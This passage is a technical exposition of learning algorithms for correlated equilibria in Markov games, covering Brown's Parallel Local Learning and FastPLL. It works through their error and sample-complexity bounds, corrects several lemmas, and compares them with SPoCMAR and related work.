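$$\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{8SH^2}-\frac{\epsilon}{16SH^2}\Big)L=\frac{\epsilon L}{16SH^2}\;\ge\;\frac{16H^2WB}{\epsilon}$$

visits during the epoch, which is the locking threshold. This is Lemma 7. In a game with three states, two steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, it applies to every pair that play reaches with probability at least 1/960.

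A pair that reaches the threshold may not lock, because the players reset it if a pair at a later step qualifies in the same epoch. But no unlocked pair reaches the threshold in the last epoch, so every pair still unlocked at the end has $q_{\hat V}(x,h)<\epsilon/8SH^2$ under the final estimates. There are at most $S$ such pairs at each step, so the probability that play reaches one of them at a given step is at most $\epsilon/8H^2$.

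One sentence in the proof of Lemma 7 omits the $S$ and gives the condition as $q_{\hat V}(x,h)\ge\epsilon/8H^2$. If the lemma covered only those pairs, the unlocked pairs at one step could have a combined probability of $S\epsilon/8H^2$, and the final bound would grow with the number of states. The lemma itself and the end of its proof include the $S$, and the calculation above supports that version, so the omission does not affect the result.

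These probabilities describe play during learning, and the output $D$ may visit pairs with slightly different probabilities $q_D$. At a locked pair, an unfinished block at the end makes up at most $\epsilon/16H^2$ of the record. Together with the error from Lemma 8, this keeps the transition probabilities under $D$ within $\epsilon/8H^2$ of $p_{\hat V}$. At unlocked pairs they may be completely different, but those pairs have a combined probability of at most $\epsilon/8H^2$. Each step therefore adds at most $\epsilon/4H^2$ to the distance between $q_D$ and $q_{\hat V}$. Writing $U_h$ for the set of states still unlocked at step $h$, this gives

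$$\sum_{x\in U_h}q_D(x,h)\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{8H^2}+\frac{\epsilon(h-1)}{4H^2}\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon h}{4H^2}.$$

This is the bound that the proof of Lemma 9 establishes.

### Deviations towards unlocked pairs

Lemma 9 limits how often players reach unlocked pairs when they follow $D$. A player who deviates might reach one in every trajectory, and the records may contain little information about what would happen there. The optimistic values account for such deviations.

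Let $V_i$ be what player $i$ expects from following $D$ in the real game, and $V_i^f$ what $i$ expects from using the swap function $f$ while the others obey. Let $\bar V_i$ and $\bar V_i^f$ be the same quantities in the imaginary game. If no swap function gains more than $\hat r$ in the imaginary game, then

$$V_i^f\;\le\;\bar V_i^f\;\le\;\bar V_i+\hat r\;\le\;V_i+\hat r+\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)\sum_{x\in U_h}q_D(x,h).$$

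A deviating player earns at least as much in the imaginary game as in the real one, because no real continuation from an unlocked pair can yield more than $H-h+1$. An obedient player may also earn more in the imaginary game, but only in trajectories where $D$ itself leads to an unlocked pair. The final bound therefore does not depend on how often the deviating player would reach an unlocked pair.

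In the variant of the two-step game where Left pays 0.6, the algorithm can end while B is still unlocked. Left is then worth 1.1 to player 1, and Right appears to be worth 1. If Right makes up 2% of the record at the first state, obedience earns 1.098 in the imaginary game, so always going Left gains 0.002 and always going Right loses 0.098. In the real game, B is worth only 0.2, so obedience earns 1.082 and always going Left gains 0.018, which is within the bound of $0.002+0.02\times1=0.022$. Always going Right would not be profitable even if B paid player 1 the maximum of 1 every time.

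Brafman and Tennenholtz use the same comparison for R-max. Whatever the opponent does, the agent's average reward in the real game falls short of its reward in the optimistic model by at most the maximum reward times the probability of reaching an unknown entry. A large shortfall therefore means the agent is likely to learn something new. Parallel Local Learning makes the corresponding progress when a new pair reaches the threshold. If no pair does so during an epoch, the unlocked pairs can no longer cause a large error.

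*Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) gives general conditions for proofs of this kind with a single agent. The estimates must be optimistic, meaning that the estimate for an action is never more than $\epsilon$ below its value under the best policy. They must also be accurate wherever the agent has enough data, and there must be a limit on how often the agent updates them or leaves the known part of the environment. In a game, what a player can earn depends on the other players, so there is no fixed best value to compare with. The estimates at locked pairs instead measure what the players actually earn there, and the regret bound limits how much a deviation could add. Only unlocked pairs need optimistic values, but all players must use them because any player could deviate, whereas R-max protects only one agent.

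### How the errors add up

It remains to bound $\hat r$, the largest possible gain in the imaginary game. Let $j=H-h+1$ be the number of steps left at $(x,h)$, including the current one. The local regret at a locked pair, converted to actual rewards, is at most

$$\ell(j)=j\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{4H}+\frac{\epsilon}{8H^2}\Big).$$

This includes the worst possible play in an unfinished block. With the same allowance, each value estimate has a local error of at most $j\epsilon/8H^2$, and it also inherits the error of the estimates one step later. The total estimation error is therefore at most

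$$d(j)=\frac{\epsilon}{8H^2}(1+2+\dots+j)=\frac{j(j+1)}{2}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{8H^2}.$$

Now suppose that player $i$ deviates with a swap function $f$. With $x'$ as the next state after the recommended action and $x'_f$ as the next state after the substitute, and leaving out the step in the notation for later values,

$$\begin{aligned}
\bar V_i^f(x,h)&=\mathbb E\big[u_i(f(a_i),a_{-i},\theta)+\bar V_i^f(x'_f)\big]\\
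&\le\mathbb E\big[u_i(f(a_i),a_{-i},\theta)+\bar V_i(x'_f)\big]+\hat r(j-1)\\
&\le\mathbb E\big[u_i(f(a_i),a_{-i},\theta)+\hat V_i(x'_f)\big]+d(j-1)+\hat r(j-1)\\
&\le\mathbb E\big[u_i(a,\theta)+\hat V_i(x')\big]+\ell(j)+d(j-1)+\hat r(j-1)\\
&\le\bar V_i(x,h)+\ell(j)+2d(j-1)+\hat r(j-1).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line bounds what the player can gain by deviating at later steps. The third replaces the value of the next state with its estimate, the fourth uses the local regret bound, and the last goes back from the estimate to the value. The estimation error counts twice because the players may underrate the state that the deviation leads to and overrate the one that obedience leads to. The total regret at a pair is thus at most its local regret, plus twice the later estimation error, plus the later regret:

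$$\hat r(j)\;\le\;\ell(j)+2d(j-1)+\hat r(j-1).$$

At unlocked pairs, both the estimation error and the regret are zero because the imaginary game assigns exactly the optimistic value. This step-by-step argument also avoids checking every swap function for the whole game separately. With two actions and 30 pairs, there are $4^{30}$ such functions, about $10^{18}$, but each consists of one local function per pair, and each pair has only four possible local functions.

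Adding up the recursion from the last step to the first, and rounding up, Brown obtains a bound that simplifies to

$$\hat r(H)\;\le\;\epsilon\Big(\frac{H}{6}+\frac{5}{16}+\frac{1}{8H}\Big).$$

The unlocked pairs contribute at most

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)\frac{\epsilon h}{4H^2}=\frac{\epsilon(H+1)(H+2)}{24H}\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon H}{4}.$$

Together these bounds come to less than $0.855\,\epsilon H$ for every horizon, which is within the $\epsilon H$ that an $\epsilon$-EFCE permits. The figure 0.855 already includes the unlocked pairs. It is nearly exact for a horizon of one step, but the bound is considerably lower for longer games. With ten steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, the definition permits a total gain of 1, and the contributions are as follows:

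| Source of possible gain | Exact sum | Brown's rounded bound |
|---|---|---|
| Local regret | 0.144 | 0.158 |
| Errors in value estimates | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| Unlocked pairs | 0.055 | 0.250 |
| Total | 0.241 | 0.449 |

The recursion is also why errors in the value estimates must be smaller than the local regret. A regret of $\rho$ at every pair, in scaled rewards, adds up to about $\rho H^2/2$, so $\rho$ must be of order $\epsilon/H$ to keep the total near $\epsilon H$. An error in a value estimate carries over to the estimates at all earlier steps and adds to the regret at each of them. Local errors of size $\eta$ therefore add about $\eta H^3/3$ to the total regret, so $\eta$ must be of order $\epsilon/H^2$.

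Lemma 9 is stated with a bound of $\epsilon h/4H$, but its proof derives $\epsilon h/4H^2$. Under the stated bound, the sum over unlocked pairs could contribute $\epsilon(H+1)(H+2)/24$, and the total would exceed $\epsilon H$ in games of 17 or more steps. The final calculation uses the stronger bound from the proof, so the theorem holds and only the statement of the lemma needs correcting.

### Independent draws at different pairs

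The players draw a whole joint action from the record, which preserves the correlation between their actions at each pair. If they always went to the same concert in the recorded play of "Bach or Stravinsky", they also do so under the output. But draws at different pairs are independent, so the recursion can use one value for each next state, regardless of the recommendation at the current state.

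A small game shows what can go wrong otherwise. At step 1, player 1 chooses Left, which leads to state A, or Right, which leads to state B, with no immediate reward. At either state, the players then play matching pennies for a prize of 1, which player 1 wins if the coins match. With fair coins, each state is worth 0.5 to player 1, so recommending Left half of the time is an equilibrium. But the mediator could link its draws across steps. After recommending Left, it uses an entry that recommends different sides at A and one that recommends matching sides at B. After recommending Right, it does the opposite. Averaged over both cases, the recommendations at each state are still independent fair coins, so they satisfy the local equilibrium condition. However, player 1 always loses by obeying and always wins by swapping Left and Right. The swap gains 1 and requires no memory.

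*Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) allows correlated policies with links of this kind, since all players use the same random draw throughout a trajectory. An equilibrium condition for such a policy has to cover the whole trajectory. The records of Parallel Local Learning satisfy only local conditions, and there is no natural way to match their entries at different pairs. In the four-epoch run, the first state ended with 20,000 entries and A with 29,800. About a third of A's entries came from an epoch that was no longer in the first state's record.

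As noted earlier, memory does not help a player who deviates from independent draws. This is a case of a general fact in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021). If the other players' policies depend only on the current state and step, a player faces a stationary environment and has a best response that also depends only on the current state and step. This remains true for a player who receives recommendations, since the current recommendation can be treated as part of the state.

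### Why the guarantee holds only from the start

Brown's guarantee limits only the average gain from the start of the game, so even a locked pair can have poor recommendations. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* calls this kind of equilibrium "non-perfect".

Suppose that at step 2 of a three-step game, player 1 has two actions at state B, neither of which gives an immediate reward. The safe action leads to a locked state worth 0.5. The risky action leads to one of two unlocked states with equal probability. Both unlocked states are worth 0 but have an optimistic value of 1. Player 1 mostly chooses the risky action, so B can reach a threshold of 1,000 visits while the two unlocked states have fewer than 500 each. B locks at a value close to 1. If another action at the first state is worth 1.2, player 1 will rarely return to B,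 and the algorithm can end before the two unlocked states lock.

The output still recommends the risky action at B most of the time. A player already at B would gain almost 0.5 by always choosing the safe action. Measured from the start of the game, this gain is tiny because play rarely reaches B. Better recommendations at B would require more visits to the states that follow it, which the players have no reason to make.

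The same limitation applies to the first state. Brown writes that the final bound holds at every pair $(x,1)$, but this is too strong, because Lemma 9 averages over the first state. In a game with three states, two steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, a first state drawn once in 2,000 trajectories may never lock, and its recommendations can be arbitrary. A player who starts there could lose the full reward of 2, but this adds only 0.001 to the average gain from deviating. The definition of an $\epsilon$-EFCE also averages over the first state, so the theorem does not depend on the stronger claim.

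## What locking costs in horizon, states and accuracy

Each time a pair locks, the players discard their data from all earlier steps and collect it again. These resets are the main reason Parallel Local Learning needs so much data. The other reason is the length of each epoch, which is large even when few resets occur.

### How often the players start again

Let $g(h)$ be the largest number of epochs in which one particular pair at step $h$ can lock. Nothing can reset a pair at the last step, so $g(H)=1$. A pair at an earlier step can lock a second time only if a later pair has locked in between. It also has to wait for a later pair before it locks for the first time, because in the first epoch some pair at step $H$ always reaches the threshold. Each of its locks therefore follows a different epoch in which a later pair locked. There are at most $S\,g(i)$ such epochs for each later step $i$,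 which gives Brown's recursion

$$g(h)=\sum_{i=h+1}^{H}S\,g(i).$$

All terms after the first add up to $g(h+1)$, so $g(h)=(S+1)\,g(h+1)$. Brown applies this down to the last step and obtains $g(h)=(S+1)^{H-h}$. Adding up the locks of all pairs, and one final epoch in which nothing locks, gives at most

$$1+\sum_{i=1}^{H}S\,g(i)=(S+1)^H+1$$

epochs. With five states this is 1,297 epochs for a horizon of four and 1,679,617 for a horizon of eight. The process resembles an odometer in which the last step of the game is the leading digit: whenever a digit advances, all the lower ones go back to zero.

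The bound is slightly loose. At step $H-1$ the sum has only one term, so $g(H-1)$ is $S$ and not $S+1$. Starting from there, the total is $S(S+1)^{H-1}+1$, or 1,081 and 1,399,681 epochs in the two examples. It falls further if some states cannot occur at some steps. With $S_h$ possible states at step $h$, the same argument gives

$$S_H\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}(S_h+1)+1.$$

In the two-step game, only the first state can occur at step 1 and only A and B at step 2, so the limit is $2\times2+1=5$ epochs, whereas Brown's formula gives 17. The variant in which Left yields 0.6 took all five epochs.

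For long horizons, however, these are only upper bounds. Brown gives no game that forces exponentially many epochs, and there seems to be no published example. Such a game would have to keep late pairs nearly unvisited through long series of epochs and then suddenly send play to them. Counters at the last step never go back to zero, so a pair there can stay unlocked for $K$ epochs only if play reaches it, on average, in fewer than one of every $16SH^2K/\epsilon$ trajectories. With five states, eight steps, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $K=1{,}000$, that is one in 51 million. The learners at earlier steps also keep trying actions that look poor, which brings some visits to late pairs. The worst case therefore looks unlikely, but it isn't ruled out, since a pair that play reaches only after several unlikely actions can easily be visited that rarely.

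The earlier lower bounds that are exponential in $H$ apply to regret against arbitrary opponents, not to the number of epochs players need when they all run Brown's algorithm.

### From epochs to trajectories

Brown does not state the total number of trajectories, but it follows from the algorithm's parameters. In the main text, the epoch length $L$ is of order $S^2H^4WB/\epsilon^2$, where a run has $B\approx H^2N^3/\epsilon^2$ rounds and a block has $W\approx S^4H^7/\epsilon^2$ runs. Multiplying by the number of epochs gives, up to constants and logarithms,

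$$\frac{(S+1)^H\,S^6\,H^{13}\,N^3}{\epsilon^6}.$$

The factors have different origins:

| Source | Factor | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | $(S+1)^H$ | Repeating earlier steps after a later lock |
| Bandit learning | $H^2N^3/\epsilon^2$ | Scaled regret of order $\epsilon/H$ in one run |
| Transition accuracy | $S^4H^7/\epsilon^2$ | Enough independent runs to measure where play goes |
| Unfinished blocks | $H^2/\epsilon$ | Enough complete blocks to outweigh the last one |
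| Rare pairs | $SH^2/\epsilon$ | Enough visits to pairs that play seldom reaches |
| Rounding up | $S$ | One formula for both minimum epoch lengths |

One of the seven powers of $H$ in the third row comes from the number of epochs, and the other six come from the accuracy. The more exact epoch length in Brown's appendix removes the last row unless $S\epsilon$ exceeds $4H$.

For five states, two actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about $10^{22}$ trajectories for four steps and about $10^{29}$ for eight. The polynomial part contributes more to this increase, because $H^{13}$ grows by a factor of 8,192 and the number of epochs by about 1,300. From eight steps to sixteen, $H^{13}$ grows by the same factor, but the number of epochs grows by a factor of 1.7 million. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the total by 64 at any horizon. Comparing with papers that use $\epsilon$ for the total gain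 from deviating, not the gain per step, adds another factor of $H^6$.

Some of these factors are easy to reduce. Ito's bandit algorithm would replace $N^3$ with $N^2$. Brown bounds the error for each next state separately, and bounding the error of the whole next-state distribution instead would reduce the $S^4$ factor in the number of runs to about $S^3$. Neither change affects $(S+1)^H$, but later algorithms remove that factor by storing exploratory policies or by freezing values for one stage at a time.

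### Learning the last step first

Brown's second algorithm, FastPLL, needs no resets, but it assumes that the game is what Brown calls $\gamma$-fast-mixing. This means that, for some $\gamma>0$, a trajectory reaches each pair $(x,h)$ with probability at least $\gamma$ when all players choose their actions uniformly at random.

FastPLL has exactly $H$ epochs, one for each step, and begins with the last step. In the epoch for step $h$, the players do the following:

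- At steps before $h$, they choose actions uniformly at random.
- At step $h$, they run the bandit algorithm with restarts and add the estimated value of the next state to each reward.
- At steps after $h$, they keep running the bandit algorithm as before, with the estimates they already have.

At the end of the epoch, each player estimates a pair's value as their average reward over the completed runs at that pair. The estimates for later steps are final by the time the players start on step $h$, so the players never have to discard what they learn at step $h$. Before step $h$, they play randomly and don't use any estimates, which guarantees enough visits to every pair at step $h$ without optimistic values.

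In the two-step game, random play in the first epoch splits the trajectories evenly between A and B, and player 1 learns that A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.2. From the start of the second epoch, Left appears to be worth 0.8 and Right 0.2. The output for step 1 uses only the second epoch, so the random choices of Right in the first epoch do no harm.

The proof adds up errors as before and bounds the total gain from deviating by $0.945\,\epsilon H$. No pair keeps a placeholder value, so unlocked pairs add nothing to the bound. The bound therefore holds from every pair onwards, not only from the start of the game. Players can learn such an equilibrium from trajectories here because the assumption excludes states they almost never see.

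Each pair needs

$$\frac{128\,BH^4\ln(10SHM/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

visits during its epoch. With $B\approx H^2N^3/\epsilon^2$, the $H$ epochs together take about $N^3H^7/(\gamma\epsilon^4)$ trajectories. Two powers of $1/\epsilon$ come from the bandit algorithm and two from the number of runs. The repair to the single-state regret bound can add a factor of up to $N\log N$, because FastPLL has no stricter requirement on transitions that would already cover it. In the example with five states, two actions, four steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, a $\gamma$ of 0.1 gives about 13 billion trajectories instead of $10^{22}$.

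Brown's statements about $\gamma$ are inconsistent. In the main text, the epoch length grows as $\gamma^{-1.5}$. The exact formula in the appendix has terms of order $BH^4/(\gamma\epsilon^2)$ and $\sqrt{B}\,H^2/(\gamma^{1.5}\epsilon)$, so the main text combines the size of the first with the exponent of the second. The first term dominates when $\epsilon$ is small. A Chernoff bound shows more directly that an epoch needs only about twice the required number of visits divided by $\gamma$, so its length grows as $1/\gamma$. In the version with shared randomness, Brown sets the target accuracy to the fifth root of an expression with $\gamma^{2/3}$ in the numerator. The exponent has the wrong sign, since it would let players learn more accurately when states are harder to reach. The numerator should contain $1/\gamma$, and $H^7$ where Brown has $H^4$.

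### When play reaches every state

FastPLL's cost still depends on the number of states $S$ through $\gamma$, although $S$ otherwise appears only in a logarithm. The probabilities of the $S$ states at any one step add up to 1, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/S$. Read literally, the condition on $\gamma$ also excludes every game with more than one state and a fixed starting point, because all other states have probability zero at step 1. The proof needs the condition only for pairs that can occur. With this correction, the two-step game has $\gamma=1/2$.

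In this weaker reading, every game satisfies the condition for some $\gamma$, but $\gamma$ may have to be very small. Suppose some joint policy reaches a pair with probability $p$. Random players choose the same joint actions as that policy at all earlier steps with probability at least $N^{-M(H-1)}$, so they reach the pair with probability at least $pN^{-M(H-1)}$. Some games come close to this bound. If a single player with two actions has to choose correctly nine times in a row to reach a state at step 10, random play reaches it once in 512 trajectories. With ten actions, it does so once in a billion. Similarly, if twenty players with two actions each must make one particular joint choice to reach a state, random play reaches it about once in a million trajectories, even though the state is only one step away. In such games, FastPLL is still polynomial in $1/\gamma$, but $1/\gamma$ is exponential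 in the horizon or the number of players.

The condition is mild when the transitions depend heavily on chance. If each step sends play to a uniformly random state 10% of the time, whatever the players do, every pair after the first step has probability at least $0.1/S$. The condition is least plausible in games where players need a series of good moves to make progress, which are also the games where a long horizon matters most.

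Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, assumes that under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is below some finite limit. This is stronger than Brown's condition, which concerns only random play and so allows players to avoid a state when they choose to. If the two-step game started again after every second step, player 1 could avoid B forever by always going Left, which would violate Zhang's condition even though random play reaches B half of the time. Under Zhang's condition, the players never have to explore deliberately, because no policy can keep them away from any state for long.

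Zhang's algorithm also needs a number of steps that grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, but it is for discounted two-player zero-sum games and learns from one continuing trajectory. The players' current policies approach a Nash equilibrium, so the players need no shared randomness afterwards. They also don't have to know the limit on travel times, whereas FastPLL uses $\gamma$ to set the length of its epochs. Because Brown's players all see the states, they could avoid needing $\gamma$ by ending each epoch once every pair that can occur at the current step has had enough visits. Zhang's players similarly hold their value estimates fixed until play has visited every state, and then change each estimate by only a small amount.

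Under the same assumption, *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) had earlier obtained a sample complexity slightly above $1/\epsilon^9$. For games that don't satisfy the assumption, it proves only a weaker form of convergence.

*Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) assumes the finite-horizon counterpart of Zhang's condition, in which every joint policy reaches every state with probability at least $\beta$. Players keep their policies fixed for a block of trajectories, estimate the value of each action and then make a small update. The paper gives every player a swap regret of order $T^{8/9}$ after $T$ trajectories, without shared randomness. The average regret therefore falls as $T^{-1/9}$, so an error of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^9$ trajectories.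 This result needs some caution because Yorulmaz and colleagues write that the sublinear guarantee in a 2025 version of the work covers only games in which players do not affect one another's transitions, while the 2022 theorems are for general games.

*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls reachability assumptions of this kind strong. It also describes a version from 2017, roughly between Brown's and Zhang's, in which one player must be able to reach all states whatever the other does, though that player still has to learn how.

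### Playing the equilibrium with shared random numbers

Neither of Brown's algorithms keeps regret low during learning, but players with shared random numbers can play the equilibrium afterwards. At each later step, all players receive the same new random number $w$, and each plays the $w$-th action in their own record for the current pair.

Suppose that learning to accuracy $\epsilon$ takes $C/\epsilon^6$ trajectories, where $C$ contains everything in the earlier formula except $\epsilon$. During this phase, a player's regret is at most 1 per step, and afterwards it is at most $\epsilon$ per step on average. Over $T$ trajectories, the average regret per step is therefore at most

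$$\frac{C}{\epsilon^6T}+\epsilon.$$

The two terms are equal at $\epsilon=(C/T)^{1/7}$, and the total regret then grows as $T^{6/7}$, the rate Brown states. Brown's $\epsilon$ also contains $N^3$ and a factor of $S^{O(H)}$ under the seventh root. Both agree with the trajectory count above. For FastPLL, the first term has $\epsilon^4$ in place of $\epsilon^6$, so the best $\epsilon$ is of order $T^{-1/5}$ and the regret grows as $T^{4/5}$.

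The exponents look similar, but the constants differ greatly. In the example with five states and four steps, $C$ is about $10^{16}$, so balancing the terms at $\epsilon=0.1$ requires about $10^{23}$ trajectories. With $\gamma=0.1$, FastPLL requires about $10^{11}$. The players need to know $T$ in advance to choose $\epsilon$, unless they start over with a doubled $T$ whenever they run out of trajectories, which changes only the constant.

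Brown measures this regret against swap functions that depend on the recommended action, the state and the step, but a player who receives $w$ knows more than that. In matching pennies, player 1 can look up what happened at the $w$-th visit to state A. If player 1 showed heads on that visit and lost, player 2 showed tails and is about to do so again. Player 1 can therefore win every time by repeating the recorded action if it won and switching if it lost, although the recommendations alone give no useful information. The regret bound remains correct, but it covers only players who ignore their own past rewards. A mediator who held all the records and kept $w$ secret would prevent this, but the scheme would then need a central coordinator, which Brown's players otherwise do without.

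## Storing exploratory policies to avoid exponential cost

FastPLL reaches late states through random play, which can take exponentially many trajectories. Parallel Local Learning instead uses the players' current policies, which change after every lock. The players can also store any policy that reaches a pair reasonably often and replay it to collect fresh data at that pair, even after their current policy has stopped going there. A collection of such policies is called a policy cover.

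In 2022, Daskalakis and colleagues introduced SPoCMAR ("Stage-based Policy Cover for Multi-Agent Learning with Rmax"), an algorithm built around a policy cover. It needs a number of trajectories polynomial in the horizon, the number of states, the number of actions and $1/\epsilon$, without any assumption about how easily play reaches the states. But it finds a weaker equilibrium than Brown's and requires the players to share random numbers while they learn.

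### The algorithm

The players maintain a set $\mathcal V$ of well-visited pairs, which starts empty, and one stored policy for each pair in it. They then repeat the following stage:

1. **Backward pass.** For each step $h$ from $H$ down to 1, the players set up new bandit learners at all states. They play $K$ trajectories with each policy stored for a pair at step $h$, and $K$ more in which everyone acts uniformly at random. In each trajectory they follow that policy until step $h-1$ and let the learners choose at step $h$. What they do afterwards does not matter. At a well-visited pair, each learner receives its reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and the average of these numbers becomes the pair's new estimate. At any other pair, the estimate is the optimistic value $H-h+1$, and every action earns exactly that.
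2. **Visitation test.** The records from all steps form a new joint policy, with an independent draw at each pair. The players play this policy for $N_{\text{visit}}$ trajectories and count how often they reach each pair.
3. **Update.** A pair outside $\mathcal V$ joins it if the players reached it in at least a fraction $p=\epsilon/16SH^2$ of the test trajectories. The new policy becomes its stored policy. If no pair joins, the algorithm ends and outputs the new policy.

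In these formulas, $\epsilon$ bounds the total gain from deviating, not the gain per step as in Brown's paper.

In the earlier example of a ten-step game, a single player has to pick the right one of ten actions nine times in a row, which random play does once in a billion trajectories. Suppose one mistake takes the player off the path for good and only the end of the path gives a reward. With two states and $\epsilon=1$, $p$ is 1/3,200.

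In stage 1, all actions have the same optimistic value, so play is roughly random. It reaches the path's second, third and fourth steps with probabilities 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, so these pairs join $\mathcal V$, as do the pairs off the path. The fifth step is reached with probability only 1/10,000, so it does not join. In stage 2, the fifth step still has its optimistic value of 6 and leaving the path is worth nothing, so the learners at the first four steps pick the right actions. Play is again roughly random from the fifth step on, and the path's next four steps join $\mathcal V$. Stage 3 adds the last two steps, and stage 4 adds nothing, so the algorithm ends.

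### Why the well-visited set never shrinks

In Parallel Local Learning, a changed estimate at a later step unlocks pairs at earlier steps. SPoCMAR avoids this by separating how to reach a pair from how to estimate its value. Whether a stored policy reaches a pair depends only on that policy and the rules of the game, and neither changes, so a well-visited pair stays well-visited. The values do change, and the players relearn all of them in every stage with a single backward pass. One pass is enough because playing the stored policies produces enough visits to the well-visited pairs at every step.

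Each stage except the last adds at least one of the $HS$ pairs, so there are at most $HS+1$ stages. The paper's lemma gives $HS$ because its proof overlooks the last stage. However, the first stage adds at least $H$ pairs, because at every step some state receives at least $1/S$ of the test visits, which is more than $p$. The total is therefore at most $H(S-1)+2$, so the lemma's bound of $HS$ is still correct for any game with at least two steps. With five states, $H(S-1)+2$ is 18 stages for a horizon of four and 34 for a horizon of eight, compared with Brown's bounds of 1,297 and 1,679,617 epochs.

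The policy cover does not have to reach every state that the players could reach together. A state may be reachable only if all players make one particular joint choice, as in the earlier example with twenty players. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that, for any algorithm, the number of attempts needed to find such a choice grows exponentially with the number of players. But an equilibrium doesn't require finding it. One deviating player can reach the state only if the other nineteen already make their part of the choice reasonably often. If they do, the twentieth player's learner finds that one action leads to an optimistic value and starts to choose it, and the state joins $\mathcal V$. Otherwise, no single player can exploit what happens there.

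### The game with a sink

The proof uses the auxiliary game mentioned earlier, in which every pair outside the final set $\mathcal V$ leads to a sink of maximal reward, so the pair's value is exactly its optimistic value.

The players need at least $J$ visits to each well-visited pair in every stage. Here $J$ is of order $H^6N/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and $N$ is the largest number of actions any player has. The visitation test is accurate to within $p/2$, so a stored policy reaches its pair with probability at least $p/2$. With $K=8J/p$ trajectories, it does so at least $4J$ times on average. According to the printed proof, the players get at least $4J$ visits with high probability, but an average of $4J$ doesn't guarantee this. They almost certainly get at least $2J$ visits, which is twice the required number.

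With $J$ visits, the average at a pair is off by about $H/\sqrt J$, plus the error from the next step. Over the whole horizon, these errors add up to about $H^2/\sqrt J$, which is at most $\epsilon/4H$. For the learners, Daskalakis and colleagues use Exp3-IX, a bandit algorithm that Gergely Neu published in 2015. Its external regret bound holds with high probability after any number of rounds, so the players don't need restarts and the number of visits can be random. The local regret is about $H\sqrt{N/J}$, which is at most $\epsilon/8H$.

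Suppose one player deviates to a fixed policy and so, as before, faces an ordinary Markov decision process. By the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002, the deviator's total gain is a sum over the steps. Each term is the average local gain at the pairs the deviator reaches. A local gain is at most the regret plus twice the estimation error, or $5\epsilon/8H$, so the deviator gains at most $5\epsilon/8$ in the auxiliary game.

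To carry this bound over to the real game, the proof runs both games side by side with the same random draws. As in Brown's proof, the deviator earns at least as much in the auxiliary game as in the real one, and an obedient player's reward differs only when the output itself leads outside $\mathcal V$. No such pair passed the final test, so the probability of reaching one is at most $pS+p/2$ at each step. Rewards lie between $-1$ and 1 in this paper, so the difference within one trajectory is at most $2H$. The total gain from deviating is at most

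$$\frac{5\epsilon}{8}+2H^2\Big(pS+\frac p2\Big)=\epsilon\Big(\frac34+\frac{1}{16S}\Big)\le\frac{13\,\epsilon}{16}.$$

By playing the finished policy and counting, SPoCMAR avoids the factor of order $S^4H^7/\epsilon^2$ that Brown's algorithm pays for accurate transition estimates.

### How many trajectories it takes

A stage plays $K$ trajectories with up to $S+1$ policies at each of $H$ steps, and there are about $HS$ stages. With the values above, $K$ is of order $SH^8N/\epsilon^3$. The total, up to constants and logarithms, is

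$$HS\cdot HS\cdot\frac{SH^8N}{\epsilon^3}=\frac{H^{10}S^3N}{\epsilon^3}.$$

The paper's first version (2022) and final version (2023) both state this rate. Later papers, including *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cite $H^{11}$. The extra factor is correct if one counts single steps instead of trajectories.

The stated rate omits a term for the visitation tests because the paper's last calculation substitutes too small a value for $1/p^2$. Each test uses about $S/p^2$ trajectories, so all of them together use about $S^4H^5/\epsilon^2$. This term dominates only if $S$ exceeds $H^5N/\epsilon$. Shorter, less precise tests would solve the problem, and the proof would still work with them. By a Chernoff bound, about $1/p$ trajectories, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to distinguish pairs that the policy reaches with probability above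 $2p$ from those it reaches with probability below $p/2$.

The dependence on the number of actions could also be better. Accurate values require $J$ to be of order $H^6/\epsilon^2$, and low regret requires $H^4N/\epsilon^2$. The paper's choice of $H^6N/\epsilon^2$ satisfies both, but the sum of the two requirements would be enough. The rate would then be $H^8S^3(H^2+N)/\epsilon^3$, which is about 17 times lower for ten steps and twenty actions.

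The algorithm also works for discounted games if the players stop each trajectory early. For example, if each step counts 10% less than the one before, stopping after 46 steps misses less than 1% of the total weight. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the number of trajectories is of order $S^3N/((1-\gamma)^{10}\epsilon^3)$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Why the policy has to depend on the step

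SPoCMAR's output can recommend different actions at the same state at different steps. A discounted game has no last step, so a stationary policy, with one rule for each state, would be simpler. But Daskalakis and colleagues proved that computing a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard, even for two players who take turns. If the policy has to be an equilibrium from every state, the problem is hard for some fixed error $\epsilon$, even when each step counts half as much as the one before. If the policy has to be an equilibrium only on average over the first state, they proved hardness for an error of order $1/S$, and hardness for a fixed error depends on an unproved conjecture called "PCP for PPAD".

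When players take turns, only one acts at each state, so there is nobody to correlate with, and a CCE is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Each state on its own is an easy decision for one player, but loops between states make the problem difficult.

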